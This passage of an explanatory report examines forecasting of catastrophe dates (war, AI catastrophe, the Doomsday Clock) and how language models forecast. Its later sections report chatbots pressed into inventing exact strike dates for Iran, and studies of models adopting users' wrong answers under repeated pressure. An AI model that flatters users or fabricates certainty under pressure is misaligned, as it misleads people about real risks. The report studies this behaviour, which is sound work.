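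That average is a poor guide for two countries moving troops toward a shared border. Similar past crises would give a better base rate, but analysts must decide which crises count as similar, and the rate depends on their choice. In the crises that people ask about most, a few officials may also know far more than anyone could learn from historical records.

A deadline turns "when will the war start?" into a question with a yes-or-no answer. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, traders buy shares that pay one dollar if an event happens by a stated date, so a price of 25 cents implies a chance of roughly 25%. This chance should shrink as the deadline approaches if nothing happens. On 18 March 2026, a market on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April opened at 25%. If the daily risk had stayed constant and US forces had not entered, the chance would have fallen to between 6% and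 7% by the time ten days were left. A chatbot that repeated the opening figure then would have given a figure several times too high.

Such markets also provide data on how soon events happen after betting opens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, fitted a constant hazard rate to 18 markets about military and geopolitical events, using event dates found by an AI model with web search. The events happened an average of 4.1 days after their markets opened. This gives a rate of 0.241 a day and a half-life of 2.9 days, meaning that half of the events happened within about that time. The half-life comes from this sample, not from the 18 markets on the conflict between the United States and Iran that the study also examined in detail.

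The figure is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the rate (0.143 to 0.365 a day) corresponds to half-lives between 1.9 and 4.8 days. An earlier version of the study, with only nine markets, gave a half-life of 2.3 days.

A larger problem is that all 18 markets ended in "yes". *ForesightFlow* (2026), which sets out the method, specifies that the rate should come from markets where the event took place. The half-life therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a war never happens. If one in ten markets of this kind ended in "yes", the chance of the event within 2.9 days of opening would be 5%, not 50%. The sample also mixes attacks with summits and announcements, and people tend to open markets when news already suggests that something is about to happen. These choices make sense for detecting insider trading, which the study was designed to do, but its half-life is unsuitable for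 forecasting a war.

A constant rate may not fit a larger sample. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Nechepurenko pooled 57 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, and a statistical test rejected the constant rate. This is probably because the pool mixed fast and slow events, since a constant rate still fitted the largest single group. When Nechepurenko had the dates of 50 past events checked a second time, the second date matched the first to the day in only 57.8% of cases, though the figure was 78.9% for the group that included military events. Researchers cannot expect an exact date for a future event if they cannot always agree on the day a past one happened.

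The market on US forces entering Iran illustrates the difficulty. Its daily average price peaked at 46% in March. On 3 April, US forces entered the country to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter, but many traders doubted that a rescue counted as "entering" under the market's rules. The price fell to 1.5% two days later and to 0.2% by 8 April. On 9 April, the market's referees ruled that US forces had entered Iran.

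Someone who asks a chatbot when a war will start may mean the first missile, a declaration or an invasion. These events have different probabilities of happening by a given date, so the answer has to name the event as well as the period. Such ambiguity is common in important cases. Of 32 markets that press reports had linked to insider trading, Nechepurenko's system could not classify 14, because words such as "strike" or "custody" did not identify a single datable event.

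### AI catastrophe

Forecasts about AI often name years. The most famous example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarizes a branch in which AI could move against humans as early as 2030.

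According to Astral Codex Ten, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of this rapid acceleration moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. The year in the title is therefore a mode, but many readers took it for a median or a firm prediction.

The group has since moved its dates in both directions. It now forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and that of Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario, from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had done better than the group expected. Kokotajlo had also revised his estimate of how quickly the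 length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4.

In a second update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group clarified that its forecasts now assume the fastest technically feasible progress, with no government intervention to slow it, so its medians will be too early if governments or companies do slow progress.

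Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and this group publishes its reasons, so changes of a year or more within a few months are no sign of bad faith. But they do show that a single year is of little use without the date of the forecast and the range of uncertainty around it. In the second update, one member of the team more usefully gave probabilities for two dates. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, and this forecaster lowered the figures to 60% and 80% because the model's estimates seemed too confident.

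All of these dates concern what AI will be able to do. A catastrophe would also require, among other things, that the systems act against human interests or that people misuse them, and that attempts to stop them fail. A chatbot that turns "Automated Coder by 2028" into "AI catastrophe by 2028" ignores these other conditions.

Informed people disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, even when they answer the same question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and specialists in AI risk how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the specialists, an eightfold difference that months of discussion did little to reduce. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT and later advances in AI.

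No later result can settle who was right. If humanity is extinct in 2100, nobody will score the forecasts, and if it survives, the outcome counts as 0 and the lowest forecast gets the best Brier score. A forecaster who expects to be scored only if people survive does best by stating 0%, whatever they believe, so the Brier score is no longer a proper scoring rule. Survival would also be weak evidence, because its probability would be 99.6% if the true risk were 0.38% and 97% if it were 3%.

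Forecasters can be graded on nearer events, such as how fast AI takes over coding work, and the AI Futures Project grades itself this way. A good record on such events is a reason to take a forecaster's views on AI progress seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of extinction, which also depends on questions that short-term forecasts can't test.

### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to convey threats to humanity through the images of midnight and a countdown (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026), but people sometimes take it for a forecast. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the *Bulletin* moved the clock forward by four seconds to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

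A chatbot can report the Doomsday Clock's setting as a panel's judgment of danger, not a measure of time or probability. The clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight at the end of the Cold War, according to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026). The 2026 setting of 85 seconds is a twelfth of that, but this does not mean that a catastrophe is 12 times as likely or will come 12 times as soon. The hands can also move back, depending on whether people have acted against the threats, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Because the clock gives no deadline or probability, no event could prove a setting right or wrong.

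### What an answer can give for each hazard

| Hazard | What is datable | Right form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known asteroid | The exact day of a close approach or possible impact | The date, the size, the latest chance of impact and the day of that estimate |
| Undiscovered asteroid | Nothing | The average rate of impacts for a given size |
| Earthquake | Nothing more exact than a period of years or decades | The chance for a named region, minimum magnitude and period, with a range where methods disagree |
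| Atlantic overturning collapse | No reliable date for the tipping point or for the collapse | The level of scientific confidence for a stated period and path of warming |
| War | Sometimes a planned date, which outsiders cannot know | The chance of a clearly defined event by a deadline, with the day of the estimate |
| AI catastrophe | At most, rough forecasts for milestones in what AI can do | The spread of expert opinion on a defined event by a stated year, with a warning that nobody can check it |

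## How well language models forecast events and dates

The best forecasting systems built on language models now estimate the chance of near-term events about as well as the best human forecasters. Researchers have tested these systems far less on dates, and hardly at all on catastrophes.

### Contests with human forecasters

ForecastBench contains two kinds of question. It generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. It takes "market questions" from forecasting platforms, where people predict one-off events.

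According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions.

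"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters', and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05, but such a test could easily miss a small difference.

A second contest compares people and machines more directly, because both answer the same questions in the same season. The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, in which automated forecasters ("bots") compete with ten professionals whose forecasts the bots cannot see. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other 198 to pick the ten best bots, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did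 equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far.

| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

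The 95% interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be slightly better. The interval for Q2 2025 ran from −28.63 to −11.41, so the bots improved a great deal in less than a year.

Individual bots did worse than the bot team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. That ranking adds up points over all the questions, which lowers the rank of bots that skipped some. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 questions and would have come fifth by average score. By summer, only four professionals outscored every bot.

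People who ask about a war or an earthquake usually ask an ordinary chatbot, which is simpler than the winning bots. Metaculus also entered its own bots, which gave an off-the-shelf model a standard prompt and a summary of the news. In spring, only one of these reached the top 20, and none reached the top ten. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that ordinary models were about six months behind the specialized systems.

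### Objections to ForecastBench

The most prominent critic, Good Judgment, sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving models with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that they do better in teams.

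The Forecasting Research Institute says its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Because the AI systems answer newer questions, the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The human sample is also small, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, along with questions answered in quantiles, but had apparently published no results from either by early December.

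FutureEval largely answers this objection because its professionals make new forecasts each season. In July, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus contests as evidence that people still had a large lead, but the two seasons of 2026 no longer show one.

A more serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives participants each event's market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) cites the institute's own finding that forecasts by the older model GPT-4.5 correlated with these prices at 0.994. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

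In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether any entries had forecast more accurately than the market price they had seen. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. A Cassi AI system and the superforecasters came closest.

Dominus also compared runs of ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price. The scores are on a scale where perfect forecasts get 100 and always answering 50% gets 50.

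| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (who also saw the price) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters also had the market prices, so the prices do not make their comparison with Cassi AI unfair. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, because a good independent forecast of a heavily traded event should be close to it too. But the typical baseline model did little better than a coin flip when it had no price. A chatbot can therefore look up the odds and give a good probability for a war that thousands of people are betting on, but its forecast for a crisis that nobody is betting on may be of little use.

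Good Judgment also argues that too many questions reward looking things up. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on data-heavy questions, so it gives more weight to the result on market questions. The criticism matters more for forecasting wars than earthquakes. An earthquake forecaster mostly needs to find the right published figure, but records are a poor guide to wars, so forecasting them takes the skill that Good Judgment says the test neglects.

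### Predicting the day

ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, and FutureEval adds numeric and multiple-choice questions, so neither contest tests dates directly. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked models for calendar dates in *SocietyBench*.

The researchers chose five real stories that had already ended: a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling on TikTok, US tariffs, the threatened removal of Super Micro from the Nasdaq exchange, and a harassment dispute at a library in Wuhan. For each story, software built a dated timeline from news reports and social media posts. Because a model's training data might include the outcomes, the software replaced every name and shifted all the dates in a story by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three other language models then tried to identify the real event, and the software revised the altered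 timeline if their guesses were too close.

Wang and colleagues cut each timeline at 25 points. At each cut, a model read everything up to that day and answered two sets of questions about later events. One set asked for the probability that an event would happen within a stated period. The other asked for the date of an event that did happen, which counted toward the score if it came within 90 days.

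The date score divides those 90 days into three periods of 30. Suppose an event happens on day 15 and a model names day 20. The model is off by five days, so the scoring program measures the span from five days before the event to five days after it. Those ten days are a third of the 30-day period, so the model loses a third of the 100 points and scores 67. If it were off by 15 days or more, it would score zero. When an event falls near the edge of a period, only the part of the span inside the period counts, so the same error loses fewer points.

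| Model | Probability score, all five stories | Date score, all five stories | Date score, US-Iran conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 60.3 |

A model that was better at estimating probabilities was not always better at predicting dates. Gemini was much better than Claude at probabilities but somewhat worse at dates. Accuracy on dates also varied between stories. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4 on dates in the tariff story but 63.2 in the Iran conflict, where Kimi did best.

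Wang and colleagues say that always guessing the middle of the correct 30-day period would score about 50. Their formula implies that this strategy never scores below 50, and would average 62.5 if events were spread evenly across each period. The six models scored between 58.5 and 65.6 on the Iran conflict, so some did worse than 62.5 and some did better. The strategy assumes knowledge of the correct period, which the models may not have known. Even so, these scores are no evidence that a model can name the day of an attack. If every miss were the same size, a score of 63 would mean being wrong by five or six days for events in the middle of a period and about 11 days for events at its edge.

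The date questions were also easier than the ones people ask about catastrophes, because every event had really happened and the models did not have to predict whether it would.

The probability score that Wang and colleagues call a "calibration score" is a weighted average of the absolute gap between forecast and outcome. It is not a proper scoring rule, and it does not measure calibration as defined above. When they scored the same answers with the Brier score, the ranking stayed the same and GPT-5.5's lead over Doubao grew from 11.0 points to 13.4. The ranking is so far fairly trustworthy, but a score of 75.3 does not show that GPT-5.5's stated chances match how often events occur.

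The hardest probability questions were those that covered the same event over increasingly long periods, from 7 to 90 days. Leaving these out raised the average score by 7.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to models assigning too high a probability to further near-term developments in a story already in the news. This bias is a problem for questions about war, because people who ask for the date of an attack have usually just read that one may be close.

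Models also scored higher on events that had not happened (76.1 on average) than on events that had (60.3). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 46.4, respectively. About half of the events in the test had happened, so a habit of answering "no" gave little overall advantage, but it would give a large one with real catastrophes because they are rare.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Since a single date is so often wrong, a chatbot might give a range instead. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models' 90% prediction intervals on numerical questions. The best model's intervals, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the true value only 79.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for Grok 4 and 75.3% for GPT-5.4. The intervals were least reliable for extremely large or small quantities.

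These questions were about amounts rather than dates, but overconfidence of this size would also matter for a date range. If a "90%" range contains the true date only 75% of the time, the chance that the event falls outside it is 25% instead of 10%. Someone who treats the end of the range as the date by which a danger will have passed would then underestimate the risk.

The errors can also be mostly in one direction. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the course of computer games, which researchers can replay many times from the same position to see the spread of outcomes. For Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilizations, they asked models for a value that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that value 55.8% of the time, averaged over 24 models. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts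 of real US measles cases from 1928 to 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the corresponding value 82.3% of the time.

More capable models sometimes forecast worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), also from the Forecasting Research Institute, examined quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, such as COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models followed the growth more aggressively and set their highest estimates too high, which made their forecasts worse overall. Scoring the same answers as yes-or-no forecasts at a single threshold made the more capable models look better. Most results from the contests with people come from yes-or-no questions, so a model could do well in those contests and still give poor worst-case estimates.

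### Rumors and recent news

Giving a model the latest news can make its forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts published before each question.

The effect depended on the topic and the model. On finance, GPT-4.1 rose from 10 right answers to 17. On geopolitics, it fell from 22 to 19. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each got one fewer right, and GPT-5 stayed at 21. With only 25 questions per topic, differences of one or two answers mean little. The examples that Karkar and Chopra took from the models' answers are more informative than the totals.

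In one example from Karkar and Chopra, a model had to say whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered "no" with 85% confidence, which was right. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence. Karkar and Chopra call this rumor overweighting, because the model treated talk of a policy as if the government were about to carry it out. They also describe recency bias, in which a few days of headlines outweigh a longer record. One model correctly answered that the S&P 500 share index was unlikely to pass 6,050 by a certain day, but changed its answer after reading reports of record highs.

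A third error came from a model changing its interpretation of an acronym. Asked whether applications to "MATS" would open in March, the model first correctly took MATS to be an academic program. After receiving news excerpts, most of them about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it answered about the show instead. An ambiguous word such as "strike" could cause the same confusion in a crisis.

These models are old, but SocietyBench points to the same weakness in newer ones, which expected too much from news stories. Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is judging how much a new fact matters. When they told models one true fact about the later course of a Freeciv game, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time when the fact made a real difference. But the models often moved their forecasts by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts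 became no more accurate. A model that is told of troop movements may therefore correctly raise its estimate of the chance of war, but raise it far too much.

### Rare and distant events

A good average Brier score shows almost nothing about how well a model estimates small risks. Suppose a catastrophe has a true chance of 0.1% and a model states 1%. This tenfold exaggeration adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the expected score. Stating 60% for an event with a true chance of 50% adds 0.01, about 123 times as much. A developer who wanted a better score would therefore work on questions with probabilities near 50% and ignore the small risks. Yet someone deciding whether to leave home may choose differently if the risk is one in 100 rather than one in 1,000.

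The Brier score penalizes stating 0.1% when the truth is 1% as much as stating 1% when the truth is 0.1%. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The underestimate worsens this score by 0.020 bits on average and the exaggeration by 0.010, which better reflects the harm that false reassurance can do.

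No scoring rule can make up for a shortage of events. If none of 300 independent possible events happens, a tester can rule out an average chance of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 such events, which is more than the number of independent occasions in history when a nuclear war could have started.

Lee and colleagues used simulated cities to get close estimates of events' true chances. They paused 15 cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, at two points each and replayed the future 1,000 times from each point. Across 940 questions about events with a chance of 5% or less, the average true chance was 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated it, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%. Every model would have done better by answering 5% each time, but choosing that answer would require knowing in advance that all the events were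 rare.

Models that tend to predict that events won't happen can still overestimate the probability of rare ones. An estimate of 5%, for example, is more than three times too high if the true probability is 1.5%. More capable models overestimated less. These results may not fully apply to everyday use, because Lee and colleagues ran most models with little or no extended reasoning, the size of the error depended on how they asked, and a city in a game is far simpler than the real world. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot pressed for the probability of an unlikely disaster will tend to overestimate it.

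The evidence on real events mostly covers the near future. FutureEval's spring questions were all resolved by May 2026, and SocietyBench's longest horizon is 90 days. ForecastBench includes ten-year forecasts, but it began collecting forecasts in 2024, so testers cannot score the ten-year ones until 2034 at the earliest. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that the resolved questions were mostly the shortest-term ones.

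There is little evidence of how well even human forecasters predict catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants in the institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, using the 38 near-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. This gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk, let alone a model's.

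Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence of accuracy than a track record. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), two AI forecasting systems put the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. The three may have agreed because they relied on the same published facts and habits of reasoning, and nobody can check their estimates until 2040. According to the article, there is also less data on how such systems handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events.

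According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single such miss would be unremarkable if it weren't part of this pattern. Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would rival them at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median specialist expected it by 2030. Several systems had matched that score by July.

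## What models say now when asked for a date

Forecasting contests require an answer to every question, but a chatbot asked for a date in ordinary conversation can give one, refuse, offer a probability or answer vaguely. Small changes in the request can change which of these it does. Most evidence about how chatbots respond to requests for catastrophe dates comes from single episodes, but experiments on similar questions help explain them.

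### Four chatbots and a strike on Iran

On 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that it had asked Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pressed them to narrow their answers. The week before, President Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal. US forces were gathering in the region, and negotiators were due to meet in Geneva the next day.

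| Chatbot | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to name a date | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | A list of events that could lead to a strike | Between the evenings of 4 and 6 March |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |

Claude first replied that nobody could know the day, that any date would be invented, and that even the decision-makers did not know yet. It repeated this when pressed. It later offered scenarios. It gave the most likely one, a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause, a 40% to 45% chance, and said the risk was highest from early to mid-March. After one more prompt, it named the weekend of 7 and 8 March. Even if the whole 45% had been spread evenly over the first 15 days of March, that weekend would have had only a 6% chance. Claude's most useful answer was therefore the middle one, which gave a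 probability and a period.

Gemini started with Iran's written response, the diplomatic talks and the end of Trump's deadline. After a longer research run, it gave an "exact window" and added that the attack would almost certainly begin at night, when stealth bombers and cruise missiles are harder to see. This detail makes the forecast sound well informed but doesn't help identify the date of the attack.

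ChatGPT and Grok named a day almost immediately. ChatGPT moved its date by two days after a longer search. Grok kept its date but added that the date was not certain, and listed events that might bring the strike forward or delay it.

The Jerusalem Post concluded that the chatbots became more specific the harder it pushed, although world events had become no clearer. That fits Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok were specific from the start, and more prompting mainly added caveats. The newspaper also varied its follow-up prompts and the chatbots' modes, so the exercise cannot show how often any of them behaves this way.

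### Grok's correct date

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on Saturday 28 February. Within minutes, people online were claiming that Grok had predicted the date, according to a second article in The Jerusalem Post. The claim spread especially fast on X, Elon Musk's social network, which offers Grok to its users.

Together, the four chatbots had named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. The exception, 2 March, fell within a wider "danger window" that ChatGPT had given. If a strike was certain to come during those nine days and each day was equally likely, there was an 89% chance that at least one chatbot would name the right day without knowing anything about the plans. If the chance of a strike in that period was only 50%, the chance of a correct date was still 44%.

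People singled out Grok only after its date turned out to be right, so its success is almost no evidence that its answer was more than a guess. The success would be stronger evidence if they had singled out Grok beforehand, because a single guess among nine days is right only a ninth of the time.

The timing also depended on secret information. An Israeli defense official told Reuters that planners had set the date weeks in advance. The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026), which draws on reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, adds that the planners adjusted the operation to coincide with a Saturday morning meeting of senior Iranian officials in Tehran. Both accounts can be true if the planners chose a date early and refined the timing later. Public information, if anything, suggested a later date, since a senior US official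 had told Reuters that not all US forces would be in place until mid-March.

Claude's statement that even the decision-makers did not know the date may therefore have been wrong. Its refusal was justified, but it had evidence only that it could not know the date itself. According to the same newspaper reports, the United States and Israel used Claude, along with CIA intelligence, to help plan and time the attack. The Claude that answered a newspaper's questions had only public information, so no prompt could have gotten the military plan from it.

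OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the exercise as a hazard because such answers could mislead people or contribute to an escalation. It records no actual harm.

### What repeated pressure does

A much larger experiment shows how often models give way when a user insists on an exact figure that nobody can know. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight current models 200 questions each. The simulated user asked each question neutrally, then insisted three times on a particular answer, which was always wrong when the question had a known answer. Another 25 questions asked for quantities that nobody has measured or that do not exist. For these, the user insisted on an exact value.

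| Type of question | Conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Exact values of unknowable quantities | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Puzzles where refuting the answer takes many clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The date of the next great earthquake is one of the unknowable quantities. Yang and colleagues attribute the fairly low rate of concession, 8.0%, to training that discourages models from stating falsehoods, since the models had no way to check the user's figure. But the user pushed only three times in these conversations. If each push had the same effect and models never took back a concession, 8.0% after three pushes would correspond to about 43% after 20. Nobody has tested this, and some models may never concede.

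The 8.0% figure may also be too low for requests like the newspaper's. In Yang and colleagues' study, the user proposed a value for the model to accept, while the Jerusalem Post demanded that the chatbots produce one themselves. A model can reject "it will be 7 March, won't it?" and still invent a date when a user keeps asking for one.

The style of the pressure made little difference. Across all the questions, plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, and false arguments and emotional appeals succeeded slightly less often. More time to reason helped on the hard puzzles, where two of the models had adopted the wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations. Both figures fell to zero at the maximum reasoning setting. However, a puzzle contains the clues needed to refute a wrong answer, and no amount of reasoning can find such clues for the date of an earthquake.

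Some models from the previous year backed down far more often when challenged. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows the number of correct answers before and after each reply.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
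|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Asking "Are you sure?" halved GPT-5.2's number of correct answers but hardly affected Claude's. A flat contradiction affected Claude much more than GPT-5.2. Neither reply contained any evidence, so a user who tests a forecast by asking "Are you sure?" may learn more about the model's training than about the forecast.

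Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. A model gained that many points if its answer was right and lost them if it was wrong. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795 points, which Saadat and Nemzer read as a sign of good calibration. But a model with Gemini's 169 right and 31 wrong answers would get 13,800 by stating 100% confidence every time, so the score does not show that Gemini could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The scoring rule is also not proper, because a model that gives its answer a better than 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected score by stating 100.

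Repeatedly telling a model that it is wrong can make its answers less accurate. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested the older Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions. Over nine rounds of "You are wrong", its accuracy fell from 41.0% to as low as 29.1%. When they repeated the question nine times without challenging the answer, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, so the challenges caused most of the decline, not the length of the conversation.

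Pressing a model is also a poor way to get an answer it knows but has not given. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but models also adopted plausible wrong answers from the user. Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same. If larger models behave similarly, a model may give a different probability late in a long conversation than it gave earlier, even without new information.

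Newer models seem to resist pressure from users better than older ones. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes this trend in recent tests. Yang and colleagues' models also gave up established facts at a low rate, which is consistent with the trend, although their questions differed from Saadat and Nemzer's.

### Choosing a year from a list

A model may name a date without any pressure if the request allows no other answer. Opper's *When is dajjal coming?* reports a poll of four models about the Dajjal, the false messiah of Islamic tradition. The models had to choose 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032 or 2034, with no option for "nobody knows".

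All four models wrote that nobody can know the year, but each then gave one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 2026 and called it a placeholder. Claude Opus 4 gave 2030 as a middle value and wrote that this was not a prediction. Grok 4.20 also gave 2030, because people who speculate about the end times mention that year most often, though its popularity is not evidence for it.

GPT-5.4 chose 2034, the latest year on the list, as the most cautious option. That is cautious if the aim is to avoid alarming people, but it would be the least cautious choice for a real hazard that people need to prepare for. As with the imaginary catastrophe earlier, the "best" year depends on which error matters most, and the poll did not specify that.

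Opper's page gives the result as "Majority — 2030", although 2030 received only two of the four votes. A reader who sees only that line will miss the warnings that all four models gave.

### Judging a date that someone else has named

The task is easier for chatbots when the user supplies the date. ChatGPT, for example, gave the prophecy for 12 and 13 October 2026 a less than 0.1% chance of coming true. Its reply to Life.ru on 8 October noted that Joshua Mhlakela, the South African pastor behind the prophecy, had previously named 23 September 2025 and moved the date when nothing happened. The new date rested on visions and religious interpretation, and there were no signs of an approaching global catastrophe.

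ChatGPT also wrote that its number was a judgment of how credible the prediction was, because science cannot calculate the chance of a supernatural event. Mhlakela had mainly predicted the rapture, in which believers rise to heaven, not the physical destruction of Earth. ChatGPT advised readers not to change their plans, spend their savings or prepare for an apocalypse, and added that Mhlakela would probably offer a new explanation or a new date afterward.

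The two days passed without an apocalypse, but this is almost no evidence of whether 0.1% was a good estimate, because a forecast of 5% would have looked right too. The reasons given for a forecast are better evidence of its quality. A reader can check that the pastor's earlier date failed, but nobody outside the planning of the Iran strike could have checked the reasons for choosing 28 February over 1 March.

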